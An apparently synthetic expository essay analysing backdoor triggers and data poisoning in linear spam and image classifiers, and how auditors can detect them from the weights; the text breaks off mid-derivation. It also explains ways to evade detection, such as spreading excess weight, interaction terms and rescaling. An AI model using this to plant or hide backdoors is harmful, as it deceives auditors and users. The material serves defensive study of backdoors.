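# Why hidden triggers in linear and sparse linear models show up in their weights

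## Linear classifiers, triggers and what an auditor can see

A backdoor is a property that someone plants in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives a label the attacker chose whenever the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The taxonomy also dates the first attacks on the training data of spam filters to 2008. The US intelligence community ran a research programme on backdoors from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that large language models remain an unsolved problem.

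Most of this work concerns neural networks, whose many layers make it hard to trace why an input gets its label. A linear classifier instead multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the input by the sign of the sum. A trigger can only work by changing that sum, and anyone who has the weights can follow the arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to find a trigger they haven't been told about. The question has some practical importance because industry still uses linear models widely for their low cost and interpretability. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) includes them in its experiments for this reason.

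### A spam filter with 10,000 words

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, introduce backdoors with the example of a spam filter. Take one with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Feature xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 if it does not, and each word has a weight wᵢ, positive for words typical of legitimate mail and negative for words typical of spam. The score of an email is

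s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

where b is the constant. A positive score means "legitimate" and a negative score means "spam". Say b is 0.5, "meeting" has weight 1.2, "invoice" −0.4 and "winner" −2.5. An email with those three words, and otherwise only words of weight zero, scores −1.2 and goes to the spam folder.

A generalized linear model passes the score through a fixed increasing function. In logistic regression the function is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the result estimates the probability that the email is legitimate. A score of −1.2, for example, becomes 0.23. Because the function is increasing, any cut-off on the probability corresponds to a cut-off on the score, so an argument about scores covers both kinds of model.

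A linear model may be called "sparse" because its inputs are sparse or because its weights are. In an email classifier with 10,000 word features, an email might contain only 150 different words, so the other 9,850 inputs are zero. The weights are sparse if training leaves only a few of them, say 400, different from zero. An auditor then has a short list of weights to read. If only the inputs are sparse, the list is long, and most of the weights on it affect hardly any email.

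The number of emails an entry affects depends on its feature frequency p, the share of ordinary inputs in which the feature is active. For example, "please" might have p = 0.3, while "feldspar" might have p = 0.0001, or one email in 10,000.

### What a trigger has to do

Suppose an attacker wants spam delivered and chooses the word "feldspar" as the trigger. Manoj and Blum describe a trigger formally as a patch function, which turns each input into an altered one, and they require that the patch leave the true label alone: spam with "feldspar" in it is still spam. The simplest patches add a fixed vector η to the input. The score then changes by

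s(x + η) − s(x) = w·η

and x does not appear on the right-hand side. A linear model therefore cannot react to an additive trigger in one email and ignore it in the next. Every score moves by the same amount in the same direction. Cinà and colleagues had to design their experiments around this, giving each class its own trigger because a linear model cannot tie one pattern to two different classes. (With word-presence features there is a small exception, since adding a word that is already there changes nothing. For a rare word this hardly ever comes up.)

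The required shift M is how far a trigger must move the score to flip nearly all inputs of the class it targets. Suppose the scores of spam emails follow a bell curve with mean −3 and standard deviation 1.3, so the filter stops about 99% of spam. A trigger that adds 3 to the score lets half of the spam through, and one that adds 6 lets about 99% through. Here M = 6, so if the trigger is a single added word, that word needs a weight of 6. It would move the score of the email above from −1.2 to 4.8 and raise its estimated probability of being legitimate from 0.23 to 0.99.

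Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derive both rates for data in which each class is normally distributed. For a linear classifier, the attack success rate is a single value of the normal distribution function Φ, which in the spam filter is Φ((shift − 3)/1.3).

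A high attack success rate does not by itself prove a backdoor. The word "meeting" raises the score in an honest filter too, so a spammer who adds enough words like it will get through without having planted anything. Seddik and Seddik likewise decline to call it a backdoor when a trigger lines up with the difference between the classes, because the clean classifier already responds to such a trigger. The relevant measure is the excess weight, the difference between the suspect model's weights and those an honest model would have. If an honest filter would give "feldspar" a weight of 0.2 and the suspect filter gives it 6, the excess is 5.8.

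### The poisoner and the supplier

An attacker who can only poison the training data does not change the weights directly. Instead, the attacker takes ordinary spam, inserts "feldspar", labels the result "legitimate" and adds it to the training set. The learner then runs an unmodified algorithm on the poisoned data. NIST calls this backdoor poisoning. In Manoj and Blum's formal version, the attacker chooses a patch and the number of poisoned examples, and succeeds if, with high probability, the learner produces a classifier that gives the target label to nearly all patched inputs.

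Papers make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Manoj and Blum's attacker knows the data distribution and the true labelling rule. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows only the number of training examples, the training settings, the range of the model's outputs and a bound on the size of the inputs, and can insert only one example. Attackers' control over labels also varies, because in some settings the victim checks the labels before training.

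The other attacker hands over a finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model, then secretly sells customers advice on which few bits of an application to change so that the bank approves the loan. This supplier has one procedure that produces the classifier and a secret key, and another that uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the classifier gives the opposite label. A supplier of spam filters could set the weight on "feldspar" to 6. A cleverer supplier could set all 10,000 weights, or choose the features.

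An attacker who poisons the training data cannot set the model's weights directly. Kaneko (2026) proves a theorem based on this restriction in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the rule that decides what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure is itself a way of learning that rule. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can therefore learn it too. The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule from such examples, not detecting a backdoor without them. It also does not cover a supplier who writes the rule directly into the weights or into the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose own results concern suppliers, think backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably fail their standard of undetectability.

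### What the auditor may hold

An auditor is whoever has to decide whether the model is safe to use, and what they can compute depends on what came with the model.

| The auditor holds | What this allows for the spam filter |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | Sort the 10,000 weights and look at the extremes. The frequency of each word and the required shift M remain unknown. |
| The weights and clean data | Compute p for every word, the spread of the scores, M and the clean accuracy. |
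| The weights and the full training set | Also search for the poisoned emails, for instance a cluster of spam labelled "legitimate" that shares an odd word. |
| The weights and honest reference models | Subtract honest weights from suspect ones and so estimate the excess weight of each word, even without any data. |

Auditors are often in one of the situations near the top of the table. Reese and colleagues explain that organisations commonly take models from vendors and public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. They therefore concentrated their programme on inspecting models after training. Weight analysis, one of their two main approaches, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. They found it worked best on smaller models and when the auditor had a reference set.

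In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), an independent preprint on small language models, the auditor starts with the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least five clean fine-tunes of that base as references. The auditor has no poisoned examples and never runs the suspect model.

Goldwasser and colleagues are more generous to the auditor, because they want to show what even a well-equipped one cannot do. They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by submitting inputs and reading off the labels. A white-box undetectable backdoor escapes every efficient test even when the tester has a complete description of the model, weights included. (In NIST's taxonomy "white-box" refers to what the attacker knows. In work on detecting backdoors it usually refers to what the auditor knows.)

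### Variance, whitening and regularization

An auditor with clean data can estimate how unusual a given change to an email is by using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. A word-presence feature has variance p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of emails containing the word. This is 0.21 for "please" and about 0.0001 for "feldspar". The off-diagonal entries are covariances, which show whether two words occur together more or less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose "prescription" and "refill" each occur in 2% of emails and occur together in 1.5%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in only 0.04% of emails, so their covariance is 0.015 − 0.0004 = 0.0146.

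A direction is a combination of features, written as a vector v of length 1, and the variance along it is vᵀΣv. The variance is 0.034 along "prescription plus refill". "Prescription minus refill" is a low-variance direction by comparison, with a variance of 0.005, because few emails contain one word without the other. The direction for a word that never occurs in ordinary mail has zero variance.

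Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1. For a word unrelated to all others, this means dividing by its standard deviation. Adding "please" to an email is then a change of about 2.2 units, and adding "feldspar" is a change of 100. The length of a change v after whitening is its Mahalanobis norm, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is large for changes that are rare in ordinary data. Seddik and Seddik measure triggers this way. Their text describes the norm as large where the data already vary, but their formula shows the opposite. Where the variance is zero, the formula is undefined and the norm is effectively infinite.

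Regularization is a penalty on large weights that the learner adds to its measure of error. L2 regularization penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and L1 penalizes the sum of their absolute values. For example, a single word with weight 6 can move a score by 6, and so can six words with weight 1 each. The single word adds a penalty of 36 under L2 and 6 under L1, while the six words together add 6 under either. L2 therefore favours spreading weight over several words, while L1 penalizes both options equally. L1 also tends to set weak weights to exactly zero, which is how a learner usually arrives at a filter with sparse weights.

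Peinemann and colleagues write the learner's whole objective for a linear classifier with L2 regularization as

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y w·x)

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is +1 or −1 for the two labels. An example adds nothing once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The constant C multiplies the errors, so a large C means weak regularization. Cinà and colleagues put their constant λ on the penalty instead, and there a large value means strong regularization.

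### Two views of the weights

Khilar argues that a trigger is "legible in the weights alone" because learning to detect one token must change the matrices that process it by an unusually large amount for that token. Cinà and colleagues report a similar effect in poisoned linear image classifiers, whose weights grew in the corner of the image where the trigger was placed. For the spam filter, the argument is an inequality showing that a short trigger needs heavy weights on rare words if it is to leave ordinary mail unaffected. Khilar accepts that proofs of undetectability exist, but replies that they all assume an adversary who constructs the weights.

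Goldwasser and colleagues argue that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". One of their constructions is a linear classifier on top of randomly drawn features, in which the supplier tampers only with the random draw. Manoj and Blum prove that when the data fill only some of the available dimensions, a poisoner can put the trigger in a direction that clean inputs never use, and that with enough spare dimensions a randomly chosen direction works. Peinemann and colleagues show that in such a case the poisoned and clean linear models give identical outputs on ordinary data. Such a direction can also combine many features. For example, sixty words with an excess weight of 0.1 each add up to 6, the same as the one conspicuous weight on "feldspar". Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted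 party has to accept the risk that it contains a backdoor.

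## Why a short trigger needs heavy weight on rare features

Suppose the trigger for the spam filter is a list of k words that the spammer adds to an email. Let t be the vector with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word. The shift w·t is then the sum of the k words' weights, and the backdoor works only if this sum reaches the required shift M. For the sum to be at least M, at least one of the weights must be M/k or more. With M = 6, a three-word trigger needs at least one word with a weight of 2 or more, and a ten-word trigger needs at least one with a weight of 0.6 or more.

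This bound relies on a limit to how far the trigger can move each feature. When a feature records whether a word is present or absent, the limit is 1. Cinà and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, which sets the same limit. Their trigger on handwritten digits was a 3×3 patch, so nine pixels had to supply the whole shift, and at least one needed a weight of magnitude at least M/9. Without such a limit, the bound fails. In the theory of Peinemann and colleagues, the attacker adds a multiple of one fixed vector to each test input and can make up for small weights by using a larger multiple.

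A heavy weight is also not suspicious in itself. In the honest filter, "winner" has a weight of −2.5 and "meeting" has 1.2, and neither word is unusual. The remaining question is which words can have excess weight without affecting the filter's results on ordinary mail.

### How much excess weight ordinary mail can hide

Let w₀ be the weights of an honest filter and d the excess weight, so that the suspect filter has w = w₀ + d. On an ordinary email x the two filters' scores differ by d·x, plus any difference in the constant. Suppose the auditor accepts the suspect filter only if the mean square of this difference over clean mail is at most τ². A mean square is a variance plus the square of a mean. The attacker can adjust the constant to make the mean zero, but that leaves the variance, which is dᵀΣd. So

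dᵀΣd ≤ τ²

The trigger moves the score by w₀·t + d·t. If the honest filter does not respond to the trigger, w₀·t is zero and the excess d must produce the whole shift, so d·t ≥ M. The attacker therefore needs an excess that shifts the score a lot when the trigger is present but changes the scores of ordinary mail very little.

Whitening puts both demands on the same scale. It turns the trigger into a vector of length √(tᵀΣ⁻¹t), its Mahalanobis norm. The weights need the opposite rescaling to keep every score as it was, and Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy and attack success rate then stay the same as well. The rescaled excess has length √(dᵀΣd), which is at most τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Hence

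M ≤ d·t ≤ √(dᵀΣd) · √(tᵀΣ⁻¹t) ≤ τ · √(tᵀΣ⁻¹t)

and after squaring

tᵀΣ⁻¹t ≥ M²/τ²

The trigger must therefore be a change that ordinary mail rarely shows. If words occur independently of each other, Σ contains only the variances p(1 − p), and the condition becomes

1/(p₁(1 − p₁)) + … + 1/(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) ≥ M²/τ²

where p₁ to pₖ are the frequencies of the trigger words. A rare word contributes about 1/p to the left-hand side. "Feldspar", with p = 0.0001, contributes 10,000, and "please", with p = 0.3, contributes less than 5.

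An attacker can reach this bound exactly. Seddik and Seddik use the same inequality to find the feature direction that responds most strongly to a given trigger, and equality holds when that direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹t. For independent words, the least noticeable excess therefore adds weight to each trigger word in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)) and adds none to other words. If the trigger is "feldspar" plus "please" and M is 6, "feldspar" gets 5.997 and "please" gets 0.003, so including the common word makes little difference.

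The expression 1/(p(1 − p)) is also large when p is close to 1, as it might be for "the". But adding "the" to an email that already contains it has no effect. If the calculation accounts for this and M stands for the average shift, each added word contributes (1 − p)/p instead, which is almost the same as 1/(p(1 − p)) for rare words and close to zero for "the". A spammer could still use the omission of "the" as the trigger, and then a heavy weight on a nearly universal word works just as well as one on a rare word. An auditor should therefore look for words that appear in almost every email as well as words that appear in almost none.

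Statistical work on poisoning gives a matching result for the attacker's best trigger. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) show that if an attacker can only alter training data and the data are normally distributed, the most effective trigger of a given length lies along the direction in which the data vary least. That trigger also has the largest Mahalanobis norm of any vector of its length. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove a similar result for linear models trained on squared error and find it numerically for logistic regression. Neither theorem shows that every working trigger lies in such a direction, but the inequality shows this for a linear model that must leave clean scores unchanged.

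Wang and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence than their theorem. They drew 100 training points in two dimensions, with variance 3 along one axis and ½ along the other, and the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis. But the classes differed only along the high-variance axis, so the best trigger was also perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and the simulation cannot show which of these two properties lowered the error.

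The auditor does not know t and has to recover it from the weights. This is easy if words are independent and the excess sits on the trigger words themselves. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) has a related theorem for images. It shows that after logistic regression is poisoned with a fixed pattern, an adversarial perturbation (a small change computed to make the model err) has a large component along that pattern. Computing this perturbation for a linear model takes only the weights, so an auditor could use it to get a rough picture of the trigger. The theorem makes two assumptions that are strong for real data: the clean images lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and a classifier can separate them perfectly with some margin.

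### The numbers for the spam filter

If M = 6 and τ² = 0.01, the two filters' scores differ by about 0.1 on a typical email, compared with a standard deviation of 1.3 for spam scores, and M²/τ² is 3,600. A one-word trigger must then satisfy 1/(p(1 − p)) ≥ 3,600, so p must be below about 0.00028, or one email in 3,600, as it is for "feldspar". For three equally frequent words, the limit is about 0.00083 each, or one email in 1,200. A spammer who only wants half of the spam to get through needs only M = 3, which raises the limit for a single word to 0.0011.

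The table gives the highest frequency that each trigger word can have when M = 6 and all the words are equally frequent.

| Permitted mean-square change τ² | One word | Three words | Ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000028 | 0.000083 | 0.00028 |
| 0.01 | 0.00028 | 0.00083 | 0.0028 |
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 0.0084 | 0.029 |

By the same arithmetic, the excess weight of any one word is at most τ/√(p(1 − p)). With τ² = 0.01, this limit is 0.22 for "please", 1.0 for a word in 1% of emails, and 10 for "feldspar".

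The choice of 0.01 for τ², which is 0.6% of the variance of the spam scores, is debatable. Flynn and colleagues studied logistic regression on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 5% of the training set poisoned. They calculate that the part of the weights that points along the trigger accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance of clean scores. So, at least for images, poisoning can produce a backdoor that affects clean scores about as little as the one in the example.

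The inequality limits an attacker only as strictly as the auditor compares scores, and an auditor who looks only at labels can miss much larger changes. A weight of 6 on a trigger word flips nearly all the spam that contains it. If half of all mail is spam, a trigger word with p = 0.002 lowers clean accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, or ten errors in a test of 10,000 emails, and probably nobody would notice. Yet the mean-square change in the scores is 36 × 0.002 = 0.072, which is seven times the limit of 0.01. Clean accuracy also doesn't reveal excess weight on a word that occurs almost only in legitimate mail, since the excess just makes that mail look more legitimate. However, a filter without a trigger would already give such a word a large positive weight, so an attacker has less to gain from adding to it.

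### Why two common words do not make a rare trigger

An obvious way around the rarity condition is to combine two fairly common words that rarely occur together. Suppose "mortgage" and "volleyball" each occur in 2% of emails. If they are unrelated, both occur in 0.04% of emails, or one in 2,500, so a rule that reacted only to the pair would affect very few ordinary emails.

A linear model cannot contain such a rule. With two words, the score satisfies

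s(both) − s(neither) = [s(first only) − s(neither)] + [s(second only) − s(neither)]

so the pair's effect is always the sum of what each word does alone. To get a shift of 6 from the pair, the attacker has to give each word an excess of 3, and then each word on its own moves an email halfway. About 3.9% of ordinary emails contain exactly one of the two. Spam scores have a mean of −3, so spam with one of the words now has a mean score of 0, and half of it gets through. The filter used to stop 99% of spam and now stops about 97%. The mean-square change in clean scores is 2 × 9 × 0.0196 = 0.35, or 35 times the limit.

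Splitting the 6 unequally is worse because it gives a larger sum of squares (5² + 1² = 26, compared with 3² + 3² = 18). Lowering the constant by 3 to cancel the effect of one word doesn't help either, because this lowers the score of every email that contains neither word.

The point holds for scores, but it holds for labels only under a further condition, because a classifier applies a cut-off, and a cut-off can imitate an AND. Suppose a better filter gives spam a mean score of −6 with a standard deviation of 1. The required shift is now 8.3, so each word gets an excess of about 4.2. Spam with one of the words has a mean score of about −1.8, and only 3% of it gets through, compared with 99% of spam with both words. Fewer than 0.2% of spam emails get through by accident, so clean accuracy hardly changes and, if only labels count, the attacker has built a trigger out of two common words.

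The tampering is still detectable in the scores. Their mean-square change is about 0.68, more than two thirds of the original variance of spam scores. An auditor who could compare them with an honest filter's scores would see this immediately, but one who had only the labels would not. The wider the honest filter's margin, the more the attacker can change the scores without changing the labels.

### Increasing links, separate curves and interactions

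The argument also holds for logistic regression, which applies an increasing function to the score. Adding 6 to the score multiplies the odds that the email is legitimate by e⁶, or about 403, and each of two words with a weight of 3 multiplies them by about 20. The model has no separate weight for the pair, although the words can seem to interact on the probability scale. An email with a score of −6 has a probability of 0.0025 of being legitimate. One word raises this to 0.05 and the second raises it to 0.5. The second increase is larger whichever word is added first, and any other word with a weight of 3 would have the same effect. The auditor should measure M and τ on the scores, where the shifts add up.

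The function affects which weights training produces. Given those weights, Flynn and colleagues' formula for the attack success rate depends only on how the weights align with the trigger and with the difference between the classes, and on the variance of the scores. The formula has the same form for every generalized linear model they study.

The argument also extends to additive models, which replace each weight with a curve:

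s(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

A feature might be the number of exclamation marks in an email, and its curve can rise, fall or jump. A trigger sets k of the features to chosen values. The resulting shift now varies between emails because it depends on each feature's original value, but it is still a sum of k separate changes. If the shift is at least M, at least one curve must rise by M/k or more between an ordinary value and the trigger value.

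A planted curve could be flat except for a spike of 6 at exactly 17 exclamation marks. That spike raises the score of every ordinary email with that many exclamation marks, so p is now the share of emails with that value. For independent features and a shift measured from each curve's average, the calculation gives (1 − p)/p for each feature, as it did for added words, and the limit for M = 6 and τ² = 0.01 is again about 0.00028. An auditor of an additive model should plot each curve over a histogram of the data and look for large changes in the curve where there are few emails.

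With one interaction term, a model can hide a trigger without putting heavy weight on any rare word. Suppose we add βx₁x₂ to the score, with β = 6, and leave the single-word weights unchanged. Someone who inspects all 10,000 word weights will find nothing unusual. The term is active only when both words are present, so its frequency is p² if the words are independent and each has frequency p. This meets the limit of 0.00028 when each word occurs in up to 1.7% of emails, or one in 60. Without the interaction, each word in a two-word trigger would have to occur in less than 0.056% of emails, or one in 1,800.

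The inequality still holds if the auditor counts the product x₁x₂ as a feature. Checking one interaction term is trivial, but a model with an interaction for every pair has about 50 million products to check, and most of them are rare.

Seddik and Seddik study a model that is linear except for one squared term, (β/2)(u·x)², where u is a direction in the feature space. Expanding the square gives products of pairs of features. In their setting, training on clean data leaves β at exactly zero, and poisoning makes it nonzero. They simulated data to match the handwritten digits 3 and 8 from MNIST and poisoned 1% of one class. The same trigger had an attack success rate of 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. They set u by hand to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger, which favours the attacker, but in their other experiments gradient descent found directions with 60%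 to 95% of the maximum response. On real data, a nonzero β does not prove there is a backdoor, because a model trained on clean data can also have a squared term when the classes have different spreads.

### Fixing the scale before comparing weights

Doubling every weight and the constant of a linear classifier changes every number an auditor might read but none of the labels. A supplier could multiply the whole spam filter by 0.1, which would leave "feldspar" with a weight of 0.6, less than an honest filter gives to "meeting". The trigger would still work because M would also shrink, from 6 to 0.6. Conversely, doubling an honest filter's weights would make it seem to have an excess as large as the honest weights themselves.

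The ratio M²/τ² avoids this problem because both numbers scale together. The factor also cancels in Flynn and colleagues' formula for clean accuracy. But the step w = w₀ + d compares two filters directly, which makes sense only if both use the same scale. A reasonable choice is to divide each filter's weights and constant by the standard deviation of its clean scores, √(wᵀΣw). A weight of 6 on "feldspar" adds only 36 × 0.0001 = 0.0036 to the variance, so the backdoor barely affects the scale.

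Dividing by the length of the weight vector is less reliable. Suppose the honest weights have length 8, with zero weight on "feldspar". Adding a weight of 6 on "feldspar" increases the length to √(64 + 36) = 10, so after division every honest weight looks 20% too small.

Cinà and colleagues track two quantities as a model learns a backdoor. The first is the length of the weight vector, which grew in their linear classifiers but would also grow if someone doubled the weights. The second is ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the clean and the backdoored weights, which doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. In the example with lengths 8 and 10, the cosine is 0.8 and the measure is 0.1, whatever factor the supplier multiplies the weights by.

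If the auditor also checks probabilities, the supplier has less freedom to rescale the weights and the constant. For the email with "meeting", "invoice" and "winner", doubling them lowers the estimated probability that the email is legitimate from 0.23 to 0.08. If the filter's probabilities matched the actual share of legitimate mail before, they would not match after such a change.

### What the argument assumes

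The algebra is elementary and I see no gap in it that a cleverer proof would need to fill.

 Its weak points are the conditions it starts from.

- The features are fixed, and the auditor knows what they are. Anyone can look up how often "feldspar" occurs. If the supplier also designs the features, one of them may be a product of two words, or something else that ordinary mail almost never activates.

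- The trigger is short. For the sixty-word trigger with an excess of 0.1 on each word, the frequency limit is 0.017, so neither the weights nor the words need to look unusual.

- The auditor knows the covariance matrix. A sample of 10,000 clean emails contains a word with p = 0.00028 about three times, which is too few to tell whether the word is above or below the limit. The full matrix for 10,000 words has about 50 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 10,000 emails or fewer has no inverse. Treating the words as independent avoids this problem, but words that tend to occur together can offset each other's excess weight on ordinary mail.

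- The honest filter does not respond to the trigger. Flynn and colleagues make a similar assumption, on the grounds that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and that nobody designs the usual image patches to match that difference. A spammer can choose words that do match it. Three words with honest weights of 1.2 already supply 3.6 of the required 6. The excess then has to supply only 2.4, and the frequency limit for each word rises from 0.00083 to about 0.0052.

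- The auditor has honest weights to compare with. Two honest filters trained on different mail will not agree exactly, and the disagreement may be larger than the trace of a backdoor. In Flynn and colleagues' calculation for CIFAR-10, with about three training images per feature, random variation in the weights accounts for nearly 20% of the variance of clean scores, roughly forty times the trigger's share. If the spam filter were equally noisy, two honest versions would differ by a mean square of about 0.68. An auditor who had to tolerate that much could not rule out a one-word trigger that occurs in nearly 2% of emails.

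## How poisoned training data puts the weight there

A spammer who can only poison the training data needs the learner to put a weight of about 6 on "feldspar". The number of poisoned emails needed depends on how strongly the learner penalizes large weights and how often ordinary mail contains the word.

### One word in fifty emails

Suppose no ordinary email in the training set contains "feldspar". The spammer adds m spam emails that contain it and carry the label "legitimate". The learner fits a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which means minimizing

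Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s(x))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training emails and y is +1 for "legitimate" and −1 for "spam". The weight w on "feldspar" affects only m terms of the sum, plus the penalty. Let r be the score that a poisoned email gets from its other words, and assume that r is the same for all m emails and stays fixed. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, so

w = (m/λ) · σ(−(r + w))

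where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), as before. The factor σ(−(r + w)) is the probability of "spam" that the model still gives a poisoned email. It measures how wrong the model is about that email, given its label. Training raises w until these m errors together only just balance the penalty.

Since w appears on both sides, we have to solve for it numerically. With λ = 1, r = −4 and m = 50, the solution is about 6.0. Each poisoned email then scores 2 and has a predicted 12% probability of being spam, and 50 × 0.12 = 6, which matches the weight. With m = 25, the weight is still about 5.3. The table also shows how much spam containing "feldspar" gets through if spam scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.3, as before.

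| Poisoned emails (λ = 1, r = −4) | Weight on "feldspar" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 60% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 84% |
| 25 | 5.3 | 96% |
| 50 | 6.0 | 99% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 99.7% |

The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so fifty poisoned emails produce the same weight among ten thousand emails as among ten million. The formula depends on m and λ only through their ratio, so one poisoned email with λ = 0.02 produces the same weight as fifty with λ = 1.

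The trigger's weight is independent of the training set's size only if the learner adds up the loss over the emails. Flynn and colleagues average it instead, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by the number of emails. If λ stays fixed, the weight then depends on the share of emails that are poisoned. For example, averaging over 10,000 emails with λ = 0.0001 is equivalent to summing with λ = 1. If the training set grows to a million emails and λ stays at 0.0001, the same fifty poisoned emails produce a weight of only about 0.5.

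Holding r fixed is an approximation, because the poisoned emails also raise the weights of the other words they contain. But those words also appear in ordinary spam, which keeps their weights from rising much. If "winner" occurs in 5,000 ordinary spam emails with scores around −3, fifty poisoned emails raise its weight by roughly 0.03.

The spammer gets the largest weight by poisoning with blatant spam. Fifty emails produce a weight of 9.5 with r = −8 but only 2.8 with r = 0, because at r = 0 the model needs less extra weight to match their labels. A longer trigger also helps. If each of the fifty emails contains the same three otherwise unused words, their weights add up to 7.0, or 2.3 each, since training raises all three at once.

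### Words that ordinary mail also contains

Suppose q ordinary spam emails contain the trigger word as well, also with a score of r from their other words. The condition for the minimum becomes

λw = m · σ(−(r + w)) − q · σ(r + w)

With m = 50, λ = 1 and r = −4, the weight falls from 6.0 to 3.8 if q is 50, and to 1.7 if q is 500. Once q is large, the penalty hardly matters and w is close to −r + ln(m/q). The weight then depends on the ratio of poisoned to ordinary spam among the emails that contain the word. If the word occurs in a fixed share of spam, q grows with the training set, and the spammer has to add more poisoned emails to keep the weight from falling.

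So poisoning is easiest with words that ordinary mail almost never contains. By the inequality between trigger and covariance derived earlier, a large weight on these words also changes ordinary scores least, so a poisoner has two separate reasons to choose them.

### The threshold under L1

An L1 penalty λ|w| costs λ for each unit of weight, starting from the first. Raising w from zero reduces the loss at a rate of m·σ(−r), so the weight stays at exactly zero unless

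m · σ(−r) > λ

Above this threshold, the solution is w = −r + ln(m/λ − 1). With r = −4, σ(−r) is 0.98, so the spammer needs slightly more than λ poisoned emails to make the weight nonzero. If λ is 10, ten poisoned emails leave the weight at zero, eleven produce a weight of 1.7, twenty produce 4.0, and fifty produce 5.4. If λ is 1, fifty emails produce a weight of 7.9. This is larger than the weight under L2 because the L1 penalty does not get steeper as the weight grows.

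This helps an auditor with a sparse filter, because a poisoning attack that relied on "feldspar" has failed unless the word is among the 400 or so with nonzero weight. The auditor still doesn't know which of those words to suspect.

### Poisoned digit classifiers

In an early study, Cinà and colleagues demonstrated poisoned weights in linear image classifiers. They trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression classifiers and ridge classifiers (which minimize squared error with an L2 penalty). For comparison, they trained SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved decision boundaries.

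One task was to tell 7s from 1s in MNIST, with 1,500 training images. The attack added a 3×3 patch to the lower right corner of 10% of the training images and switched their labels. That corner is almost always blank in MNIST, so the patch is like a word that ordinary mail does not contain.

To follow the backdoor as it forms, they multiplied the loss on the poisoned images by a factor β and gradually raised β from 0 to 1. This is the same as gradually raising m in the one-word formula. As β rose, the weight vectors of the linear classifiers got longer, except in those separating 5s from 2s, which were already complex before poisoning. SVMs with a very flexible kernel fitted the poisoned images without a longer weight vector.

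The high weights mentioned earlier, in the corner with the patch, appear in plots that compare a clean SVM with a poisoned one. The plots are good evidence of where the weight goes, but an auditor would have a harder task than the researchers, who knew where the patch was and had the clean weights for comparison. The researchers chose a local patch for these plots because the effect of a trigger that covers the whole image is harder to see.

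Stronger regularization made models learn the backdoor more slowly. When trained to distinguish 7s from 1s, logistic regression learned it quickly with λ = 0.01 and much more slowly with λ = 10. Across their experiments, Cinà and colleagues found settings at which clean accuracy was high and the backdoor did not work. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible.

The one-word formula explains why these settings exist. Raising λ from 1 to 10 has the same effect on "feldspar" as removing nine tenths of the poison, so the weight falls from 6.0 to 3.3. The weight of a word that occurs in thousands of emails hardly changes. But legitimate rare words also lose much of their weight, so the paper advises designers to accept a small loss of accuracy for this protection.

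The paper is inconsistent about whether strong or weak regularization protects linear classifiers. Its introduction and its discussion of the learning curves credit strong regularization, and a later paragraph advises designers to regularize as much as possible. But one sentence states that for linear classifiers the safe region "equals low-regularized classifiers". Two captions also give the larger λ to the more complex SVM, the reverse of what the paper's objective implies, possibly because the software used a parameter that multiplies the errors instead of the penalty. The objective supports the paper's general conclusion that strong regularization protects.

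### When a stronger training trigger weakens the backdoor

With word-presence features, the trigger is either there or not. Suppose instead that the filter counts how often each word occurs, and the spammer puts "feldspar" a times into each poisoned email. The formula becomes

w = (m·a/λ) · σ(−(r + a·w))

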